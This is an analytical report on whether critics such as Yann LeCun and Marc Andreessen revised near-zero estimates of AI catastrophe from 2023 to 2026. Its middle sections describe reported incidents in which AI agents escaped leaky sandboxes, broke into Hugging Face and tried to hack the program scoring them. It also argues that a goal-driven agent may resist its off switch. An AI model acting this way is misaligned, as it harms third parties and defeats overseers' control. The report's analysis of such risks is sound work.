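# Have prominent critics changed their near-zero estimates of AI catastrophe?

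## What counts as a near-zero estimate, and what happened between 2023 and 2026

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. For years it was half-joking shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the most cited scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning publicly about AI. Interviewers started asking people for their numbers, and the answers ranged from zero to more than 99%.

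Several well-known people answered at the bottom of that scale. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the probability at zero, the software engineer Grady Booch at about zero, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argued at length that the fear was misplaced. AI systems have changed a great deal since, and so have the public statements of some of the people who build them. It is hard to tell from the record whether the critics' estimates have changed too, because people rarely answer the same question twice.

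### Numbers, comparisons and dismissals

A near-zero estimate is a stated probability of AI catastrophe of about 1% or less, or a dismissal without a number that amounts to one. People have stated the probability as a percentage or by comparing catastrophe with some other unlikely event.

An estimate depends heavily on what the speaker counts as doom. The broader meaning, existential catastrophe, covers both human extinction and a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, but some people mean extinction alone. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction at about 20%. Hinton's two figures in 2024 differed for another reason. His own impression was more than 50%, which he lowered to 10–20% to allow for the opinions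 of others.

A percentage can also bundle several judgments together. Bengio told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he had arrived at around 20%. Among his inputs were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The skeleton of that reasoning is a product:

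P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI in the period) × P(catastrophe, given human-level AI)

With 0.5 for each factor, the product is 0.25, close to Bengio's eventual estimate. A critic might think human-level AI is very unlikely this decade, say 2%, but agree with Bengio about the danger if it comes. The product is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Another critic might expect such AI with 90% confidence but think it almost certainly harmless, which gives 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. These two critics have nearly the same p(doom) even though they disagree about both factors. Rapid progress ought to trouble the first critic, and misbehaving AI ought to trouble the second.

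Comparisons are more vivid but harder to interpret. LeCun called AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. That comparison needs a time span, because the chance of such a strike over a century is roughly a hundred times the chance over a year. Booch likened AI catastrophe to all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moving into one corner and suffocating him. Physics allows this but makes it so improbable that nobody will ever see it. Taken literally, the comparison means that AI catastrophe is impossible for practical purposes, though most listeners probably take it as emphasis.

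Dismissals leave the most room for interpretation. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) reasoned that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side if he was wrong. He worried far more about humans using AI against one another. But he also saw "tremendous value" in political and industry work on the risks that advanced AI poses to human safety, which suggests he doesn't put the probability at zero. His "not worried" could mean 0.1% or 3%, a range that includes risks an insurer would find alarming.

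A list of p(doom) figures has to reduce all this to one entry per person. One crowd-edited public list had 39 names in December 2026, and only four were at 1% or below: Andreessen (0%), Booch (about 0%), LeCun (below 0.01%) and the developer known as 15, who founded the speech-synthesis site 15.ai (below 1%). The entries for Andreessen, Booch and LeCun date from 2023 and 2024, and 15's dates from September 2026. A few other entries are compatible with a near-zero estimate but don't state one. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are both listed at "more than 0%", which would be true of nearly everybody, and the notes beside their names make clear that both take the risk seriously.

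The dates on the list are not fully reliable. Andreessen's entry is dated 19 June 2024, apparently the day an editor looked up the source, a New Yorker article published that March. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is dated 2025 but relies on an interview from 2011. Old dates are also common among high estimates as well as low ones. Bengio's 20% is from July 2023, and only five of the 39 entries are dated 2026. The list records what volunteers happened to find, so a near-zero figure from 2024 that is still listed in December 2026 is very weak evidence of what that person thinks now.

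### Held, revised, qualified, disengaged

We can distinguish four outcomes for an estimate. Suppose an economist told an interviewer in 2023 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was half a percent.

- She *held* the estimate if she repeats it, or an equivalent dismissal, after new evidence. In late 2026 an interviewer brings up the year's events and she answers that half a percent still sounds right.
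- She *revised* it if she gives a different number for the same question: "I'd say 4% now."
- She *qualified* it if she replaces the flat figure with a range, a time limit or an "only if" condition: "Under 1% before 2035. After that it depends on whether we let these systems run the power grid."
- She *disengaged* if she stops answering the question or rejects it as a question: "Nobody can put a probability on that, and I'm not going to pretend I can."

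Real statements do not always fit just one of these categories. On 9 September 2026, 15 wrote on X that the figure was under 1% and "hasn't changed much", calling a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow awesome but no reason for alarm. That counts as holding an estimate. A day later, 15 defined the figure as the probability that AI makes humans extinct by 2100, and justified it by saying that people will always find ways to intervene. The number was the same, but it now had a deadline and covered only extinction. Such a shift may only be a clarification, but it can also conceal a change of mind, since someone who moves from "catastrophe" to "extinction" can keep the same percentage while becoming more worried about catastrophes short of extinction.

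Silence is different from declining to answer, which at least shows that the critic heard the question. A critic who has said nothing since 2024 may think the matter settled, may have changed their mind and prefer not to announce it, or may not have been asked. All three are plausible for a busy executive or professor, and silence is about as likely if the view stayed the same as if it moved, so it barely favours either conclusion. It does count a little against a loud reversal, because reporters would have covered a famous sceptic's conversion in the autumn of 2026. But a quiet drift from 0.1% to 3% would leave no trace, and reporters also under-report critics who repeat that they are unworried.

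### From the Statement on AI Risk to September 2026

The critics first had to answer the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gave no probability, date or mechanism, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have signed it in good conscience. The signatures showed that concern had reached the centre of the field, but the statement gave sceptics no new facts about AI. Opponents replied that the field's earlier predictions had failed, as with self-driving cars, and that companies profit when the public believes their products are immensely powerful.

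AI capabilities did change over the next three years, and the clearest measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then ran AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, as METR researcher David Rein discussed in episode *47* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

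The comparison between one hour and 27 hours is rough because the task set changed, and a horizon at 50% success means the model fails on half the tasks of that length. Even so, an agent that can carry a project through more than a day of skilled work is a different kind of system from the chatbots of 2023. Anyone whose near-zero estimate depended on AI being too weak to pursue a plan has needed to find another reason for it. The measurement doesn't show what such an agent will try to do.

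Evidence on that point came in 2026 from what the press called rogue AI incidents, in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. In the best known incident, in July, OpenAI agents got out of the closed environment they were working in and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026) noted in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the same acts by a person would count as a crime. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June.

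The agents at Hugging Face attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and they also tried to hack the program that was scoring their work. A sceptic can call that a software fault with a trivial aim, a better score. Someone who takes p(doom) seriously will answer that the standard argument for concern has always been about systems that pursue ordinary goals by means their makers would forbid. The incident fits that argument well. But it came nowhere near threatening human survival, so it counts mainly against critics who had said that AI would never act against its makers' wishes, and only a little against those who had said that people would catch it in time.

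Then, within five days in September 2026, three people from Anthropic brought the subject to an audience of millions. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years on AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, and that he told Axios he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. That answers the usual charge of hype fairly well, but it is not evidence for his warning. Forlini complained that Coxon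 had offered no documents, no specific examples of negligence and no proposal that a regulator could act on.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct about what the staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate is narrower than most p(doom) figures because it covers only extinction within ten years. Hubinger's probability of any existential catastrophe at any time must be at least as high, and is presumably higher. The extinction estimate is at least ten times a near-zero estimate of 1% and at least a thousand times LeCun's 0.01%. Vague definitions can't explain a thousandfold difference.

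Other researchers agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Christiano, who had by then served as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His 50% estimate from 2023 had applied to the years after somebody builds powerful AI, whenever that might be, so the near-term timing was new in 2026.

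In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called the essay a real reversal and summarised Amodei's two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was the Hugging Face breach, from which Amodei concluded that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do far greater damage. According to Franzen, Amodei thought AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

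Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei were worried about AI long before 2026, so a sceptic learns little from their repeated warnings and more from their changes of position. Amodei still thinks the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development was premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. In a 2026 essay he asked for a slower pace himself and named the developments that had changed his mind. Critics can dispute whether those developments justify his conclusion, but they can less easily dismiss the essay as a repeat of old warnings. Amodei also had a commercial interest, because his company was preparing to list on the stock market, though people will disagree about whether a call to slow down helps or hurts a listing.

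### Public concern, 2023 to 2026

Public concern that AI might end humanity fell or stayed about the same between April 2023 and June 2025, while AI systems became much more capable. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about this risk, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. According to YouGov (2025), it had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and was back at 43% in June.

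YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the most recent round of polling in September 2026, put concern among liberals at 61%, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45% in 2023.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar dip and recovery on a milder question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 moved the most, from 30% in 2023 to 47%. Higher figures circulated in September 2026. In a Blue Rose Research poll, 64% said it was likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though a technology think tank had earlier criticised the firm's AI polling for leading questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about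 a potential threat to human survival. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so neither figure is evidence of a rise from YouGov's 43%.

None of these percentages is a p(doom). A person can be very concerned about an outcome they consider improbable, and YouGov's question does not separate concern from perceived likelihood. Asking about likelihood does not fully solve the problem. In the April 2023 poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion.

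## Yann LeCun's estimate, 2023 to 2026

Yann LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, in which large neural networks learn from data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 and is a professor at New York University. Unlike them, he has dismissed the danger from AI since at least the spring of 2023. He usually gives reasons, so we can check whether his argument has changed as well as his estimate.

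### The Paris press event and the Munk Debate

LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the Statement on AI Risk. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he saw "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it would take many years. He said that people who imagined AI taking over the world were projecting human nature onto machines. He argued that any such AI would have an off switch, and that developers would not build a system they realised was unsafe. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

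Digital Trends contrasted LeCun's remarks to the BBC with Hinton's reply when CBS asked about AI "wiping out humanity": "That's not inconceivable." In a Facebook discussion that spring, LeCun had written that he thought neither Hinton nor Bengio gave such an outcome any significant probability. In July, Bengio told an interviewer that his own estimate was around 20%. LeCun had misjudged what two of his closest peers believed, and learning this doesn't seem to have changed his own view.

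Later in June he took part in a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian public debate series, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion, wrote in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that LeCun and Mitchell opposed it for nearly opposite reasons. In his account, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, through research like his own rather than through language models. Mitchell thought that language models had fundamental limits and that LeCun's research programme would fail too, so AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

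Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumes the motion is false, since whether extinction deserves attention depends on how likely it is. He also thought nobody should be 99% sure that the field is more than 30 years away from anything. Deep learning had been an obscure specialty thirty years earlier, and researchers were already working on several abilities that language models might lack, such as causal reasoning and intuitive physics.

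Mitchell seemed to want a tested quantitative model before she would take the risk seriously. Byrnes replied that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, nobody would call the danger negligible, even without a validated model of it. The analogy is a little unfair to Mitchell, since everyone in it can see the ships and she doubts that anything comparable is coming. His point about timing is stronger, because a near-zero estimate that rests on AI being far off requires great confidence about the pace of research over several decades.

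LeCun cannot justify his estimate by arguing that human-level AI is far off. Bengio's method of multiplying probabilities, which gave him 20%, shows why. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually outsmart people, so over a long enough period his probability of human-level AI is close to 1. To keep p(doom) below 0.01%, he must also put the chance of catastrophe given such AI below 0.01%. If the chance of human-level AI in the next 20 years is 50%, the conditional chance over that period must be below 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Either way, he has to be almost certain that everybody who builds such a system will keep it under control.

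In the debate, LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark answered that people must acknowledge the risk to solve it. Byrnes compared the disagreement to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a whole city because fire codes and fire brigades stop them, but the fire chief has to treat the possibility as extremely serious. As chief AI scientist of a company that built large AI models, LeCun was closer to the fire chief.

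### Asteroids and nuclear war

The published percentage for LeCun is second-hand. In April 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put his estimate at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". TechRadar did not quote him or say where he had given the figure, and it directed readers to an online list for other people's estimates. That may have been the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's list has "less likely than an asteroid" beside LeCun's name. It ranks his estimate just below that of a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and just above the yearly risk of a shark attack. The crowd-edited list that has LeCun below 0.01% cites TechRadar. The percentage may therefore be an editor's conversion of a comparison LeCun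 made, and its exact size deserves little weight.

Taken literally, the comparison is much stronger than the percentage. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If impacts of that size happen about once in 66 million years, the chance of one in a given century is

100 ÷ 66,000,000 ≈ 1 in 660,000

or about 0.00015%. A probability of 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, which is 66 times as high. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out this century is probably lower still, since some people might survive such an impact and astronomers know of no object that size on course for Earth. A single impact is also a thin basis for a rate, but the order of magnitude is enough here. Nobody could know that the danger from a technology is below one in 660,000 when, as LeCun himself says, nobody has invented the technology yet. He more likely meant that the risk is too small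 to think about.

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported LeCun's view that any guess is a wild one, but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This looser comparison is compatible with his old estimate but doesn't commit him to it. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5% could call 0.5% a lot less likely, and 0.5% is fifty times the 0.01% in his old estimate. Calling every guess wild also partly rejects the question. Axios gave no date for the remark, so it may be older than the article. If it is recent, it is the closest LeCun has come to qualifying his estimate.

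### From Meta to AMI Labs

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S." According to TechSpot's (2024) summary of the interview, his explanation was about large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. He said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and weren't as smart as a house cat. He said people overrate them because we usually assume that anyone good with language is clever.

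That answers only part of the Journal's question about what AI would become, because LeCun expects AI to match human abilities by another route. At Meta he was already working on one, which he called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such systems need to learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, have a consistent memory, and plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective".

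LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop his own approach to AI. In January 2026 he warned in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", and NYU (2026) summarised his complaint as too heavy an emphasis on language models. By June he was raising $1 billion for his approach (Constantin, 2026), so he now has a commercial interest in the claim that language models will fall short.

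### The interviews of October 2026

The headline of Fortune's 1 October 2026 article, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to extinction. According to the article itself, he used the phrase about the year's rogue AI incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the interview for The Next Web, keeps the two statements separate.

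The mix-up could mislead people who collect estimates, because "zero concerns" about extinction sounds like a probability of zero, while someone who is not worried "at all" could hold any of a range of small probabilities. Still, LeCun dismissed the danger as flatly as he had in 2023, and he did so after months of incidents he had clearly heard about, so in this report's terms he held his estimate.

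LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". He also called Dario Amodei "deluded". The Decoder reported that he had already used that word about Amodei while at Meta.

He has been less consistent about why AI executives issue warnings. In May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he advised people to ignore AI chief executives because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings drive customers away, a wish to sell products does not explain them well, though executives can misjudge what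 sells. He also complained in May that extinction stories were making some high school students depressed. That is a reason to speak carefully about the risk, but neither the harm to students nor the executives' motives are evidence of how large the risk is.

On 12 October he spoke at a round table on industrial AI in Seoul. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He was replying to calls from Amodei and others for a slower pace. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards.

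### Why LeCun expects people to stay in control

The claim LeCun repeats most often in his argument is that language models lack an adequate model of the world. Such a model predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action, which lets the system compare plans before carrying any of them out. LeCun thinks that today's AI relies on information from its training and understands the real world poorly. If so, it would be bad at seizing power, which takes foresight about physical events and people's reactions.

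Evidence from 2026 partly contradicts him. An agent that carries a software project through more than a day of skilled work must be planning in some sense. But planning is unusually easy in software, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again in seconds. LeCun could be right that the same agent would do badly in a factory or a war.

The limits of language models offer only temporary protection, by LeCun's own account. AMI Labs aims to give AI the world model, memory and planning that he says it lacks. If the company succeeds, those limits will no longer support a low estimate of risk, and LeCun's estimate will depend entirely on what he believes about more capable systems.

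LeCun believes that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. In his view, people seek status and power partly because their ancestors were social animals that benefited from it, and machines have no such ancestry. In a spring 2023 online exchange, he wrote that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to want to take over, and that engineers will obviously design them not to.

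LeCun is right that a system can be intelligent without being ambitious, but the usual argument for concern doesn't need an ambitious machine. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to earn the highest possible return on a portfolio. More money, more computers and access to more accounts would help, and so would staying switched on. A capable planner will tend to seek these things whatever its goal, unless its designers have given it a strong enough reason not to. LeCun's off switch is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent with a job to finish has a reason to keep people from using it. Understanding human morality wouldn't be enough to prevent this either. Byrnes, replying to Mitchell, pointed out that some people know murder is wrong but don't care, and an AI could be like them.

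LeCun also expects people to have time to react. In Seoul he said AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly emerge and rule over humanity. In 2023 he had called such a sudden jump "utterly impossible". If progress is gradual, dangerous behaviour should appear first in weak systems, where it does little damage and engineers can correct it.

METR's measurements fit a steady trend better than a sudden jump, which supports LeCun, but the trend is steep. At tenfold growth a year, a government that took two years to write a rule would be applying it to agents with time horizons a hundred times as long as those of the agents it had studied. Gradual progress is reassuring only if people respond to early failures faster than the systems improve.

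Finally, LeCun thinks that engineers can build obedience into the design. He described such a design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has since spoken of adding guardrails to it. For each possible sequence of actions *a*, the system uses its world model to predict the resulting state of the world, *s(a)*. It then carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost:

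minimise C_task(s(a)) + C_guard(s(a))

The cost C_task is high if the system has not done what its user asked. The cost C_guard is high if the predicted result would injure somebody or break some other rule. Engineers fix C_guard in advance so that the system cannot learn to evade it. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a knife from a crowded kitchen. The quickest path may have the lowest C_task, but if it brings the blade close to a child, C_guard makes the total cost higher than for a slower path.

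The proposal is attractive because the system evaluates safety every time it chooses an action. But it works only if C_guard correctly measures harm, including kinds that its designers never thought of. A powerful search for the best-scoring plan will also find plans that the guardrail wrongly scores as harmless. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident gave a crude example of this problem when they tried to hack the program scoring their work.

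Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for people, and that most of his disagreement with LeCun is about whether it would. For example, LeCun argues that good people will use their powerful AIs to stop bad people's AIs, but in Byrnes's view that helps only if somebody knows how to build an AI that is both powerful and good.

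LeCun replied in 2023 that without a half-credible design for human-level AI, people were discussing "the sex of angels". This is a fair objection to detailed predictions of disaster, but it also applies to his own prediction. If nobody can say much about a system's safety before its design exists, nobody can be 99.99% sure that engineers will make it safe, and estimates should be well away from both 0% and 100%.

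### What depends on good engineering

LeCun's 2023 remarks already made safety conditional on good engineering. In Paris he said that people just don't build a system once they realise it is unsafe. In the online exchange that spring, he said that in the worst case, engineers would fail to find a way to make AI safe and so would never deploy it. The condition about safety standards that he attached to his jet comparison in Seoul therefore did not weaken his earlier position.

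His tone changed slightly. In 2023 he predicted that developers would meet the condition, because no sensible company would release an unsafe system. The Seoul remark leaves open whether anyone has set the proper standards yet. That difference could easily come from a journalist's summary or from translation, so it is weak evidence that his view changed.

Most of what LeCun says about future systems supports the claim that people will notice the threat and deal with it. Calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous" suggests instead that it does not exist. Someone who relies on people noticing has good reason to want careful tests for dangerous behaviour and institutions that can halt a project that fails them, but LeCun has mostly used the argument to oppose restrictions. In 2023 he rejected rules that would keep research "under lock and key", and in Seoul he spoke against slowing down.

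His comparison with jets shows how heavily his estimate depends on the condition. Aircraft became safe over decades, and engineers learned much of what they know from wreckage. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because of metal fatigue, and later designers applied what investigators found. Regulators now also require extensive tests before a new airliner can carry passengers.

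AI could follow the same path as jets if every early accident is survivable. LeCun's belief in gradual progress implies that every one will be, since weak systems should fail before strong ones. His opponents worry about a first serious failure that leaves nobody able to investigate it. The jet comparison cannot show which side is right, because no aircraft accident could have ended aviation.

### Leaky sandboxes

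LeCun blames the rogue-agent incidents on the developers' poor security. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He said the developers had meant to keep them in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, but that these were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs do not understand the basics of cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had similarly said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

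Much of this is plausible. Secure containment of untrusted software is an old, well-studied problem, and a company that neglects it is at fault. The explanation also doesn't assume hidden malice in the agents, and nothing known about the Hugging Face breach requires it. If poor containment was the only problem, better engineering would fix it at modest cost.

But "exactly what they've been asked to do" is true only in a narrow sense. Nobody asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. They did it to get a better score. By describing them this way, LeCun in effect accepts what worried researchers conclude from the incident, that an ordinary goal is enough to lead an AI to do damage. In 2023 he dismissed AI takeover as human nature projected onto machines, but these agents exceeded their limits without anything like human nature.

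LeCun's diagnosis also counts against his own estimate. He expects AI to be safe because competent people will build it carefully and hold back anything unsafe. If a leading developer put capable agents in horribly designed sandboxes, and many others lack a basic grasp of security, then some of the people he is counting on are not very competent and may fail to prevent a preventable disaster. An OpenAI safety researcher drew the opposite conclusion from the same fault. Forlini noted that the researcher had made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, and had given it as one of the main reasons why AI may cause "great harm to the world".

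LeCun could reply that the July breach was an early, survivable accident of the kind engineers learn from. That is a reasonable position, and the next few years will test it. However, developers will have to do more than fix known sandbox flaws, because more capable agents can find subtler ones and may escape a sandbox that would have held the agents of July 2026.

### What did move

LeCun's description of language models has changed more than his view of the danger. In October 2024 he said they lacked reasoning and planning. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were powerful but "still not very good at reasoning". That June, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said language models were superhuman at translation and some coding, though French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* also quoted him as saying "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. In Seoul he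 said current AI merely reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

That is a large exception. Mathematics is close to a pure test of reasoning, and LeCun made the concession a month after the Navier–Stokes proof. The rogue agents did their damage in software. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, and one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slower pace was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

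LeCun can reply that faster coding won't supply the new ideas and physical data that a world model needs. But it should speed up the testing of new ideas, at AMI Labs as well as elsewhere. If AI can contribute original work in mathematics and software, the human-level AI he expects from his own line of research could arrive sooner than he thought in 2023, and his claim that progress will stay gradual is less certain.

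His timeline is harder to trace because his statements are vague. In June 2023 he said "many years" in Paris and, by Byrnes's account, 5 to 20 years in the debate, which would mean between 2028 and 2043. In May 2026 he said that current progress was "not going to take us to human-level AI for quite a while". That would be an odd description if he still held the earlier range, under which human-level AI could be only two years away. His timeline may have lengthened, or he may have been speaking only of language models. The second explanation fits his other remarks better, and if it is right, his forecast for AI in general may not have changed.

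For many years LeCun advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Language models learn this way. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he said he had not expected the method to succeed mainly in language. He may still be right that language models will stop short of human-level intelligence, since a method can go further than expected and then stall. But he has underestimated what this method could do with language before, and an estimate of 0.01% allows very little for the possibility that he is underestimating it again.

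## Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero

Marc Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers in the 1990s and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. He dismisses the danger because he thinks the idea that an AI could decide to kill people makes no sense, however powerful the AI becomes. LeCun instead expects engineers to make powerful AI safe, which they could fail to do.

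### Where the 0% comes from

The 0% on the crowd-edited list comes from Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. Andreessen's main statement on the subject, published nine months earlier in June 2023, gives no probability. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and called the idea that it will develop a mind of its own and try to kill us "a superstitious handwave".

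Zero is a fair translation of that, but it applies to a narrower question than p(doom) does. The essay discusses five possible harms, which are that AI will kill us all, ruin society, take our jobs, cause crippling inequality, or lead to people doing bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) covered his concession that people will use AI for crime and other harm. He proposed enforcing existing laws and also using AI for defence.

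Somebody who used AI to design a pandemic virus could cause a catastrophe without the AI deciding anything. If we ignore cases that involve both,

p(doom) = P(AI causes a catastrophe by itself) + P(people use AI to cause one)

Andreessen's argument makes the first term zero but doesn't affect the second. If he put the second at 0.2%, his p(doom) would be 0.2%, which is still near zero but would have to rise if AI became much better at biology.

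### The category error

Andreessen calls it "a profound category error" to think that an AI might want to kill us. He argues that living things want to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to compete, and that an AI has no such history. In his view, AI is mathematics and code running on computers that people build, own and control, so it has no wants and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

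A category error is the mistake of treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Saying that the number seven probably weighs less than a gram is a category error, because numbers don't have weights. If Andreessen is right that software can't want to kill, just as numbers can't have weights, the probability that an AI will want to kill us is exactly zero.

An argument from experience could never get that low. Suppose he had said instead that people have built many AI systems and none has tried to kill anyone. A simple rule for such cases, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance that the next system will be the first to try at

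1 ÷ (n + 2)

where *n* is the number of harmless systems so far. After 1,000 systems the chance is about 0.1%, and after a million it is about one in a million. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The rule also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each generation is much more capable than the last.

So the category argument gives Andreessen something that no amount of good experience with AI could. The price is that later experience can't count against him either, since no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. He would also have to be completely certain that the argument is sound. Suppose he were 99% sure of it, and thought that if it was wrong, the risk was 10%. His estimate would be

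0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what it takes to have a mind or a purpose, so 99% would already be very confident.

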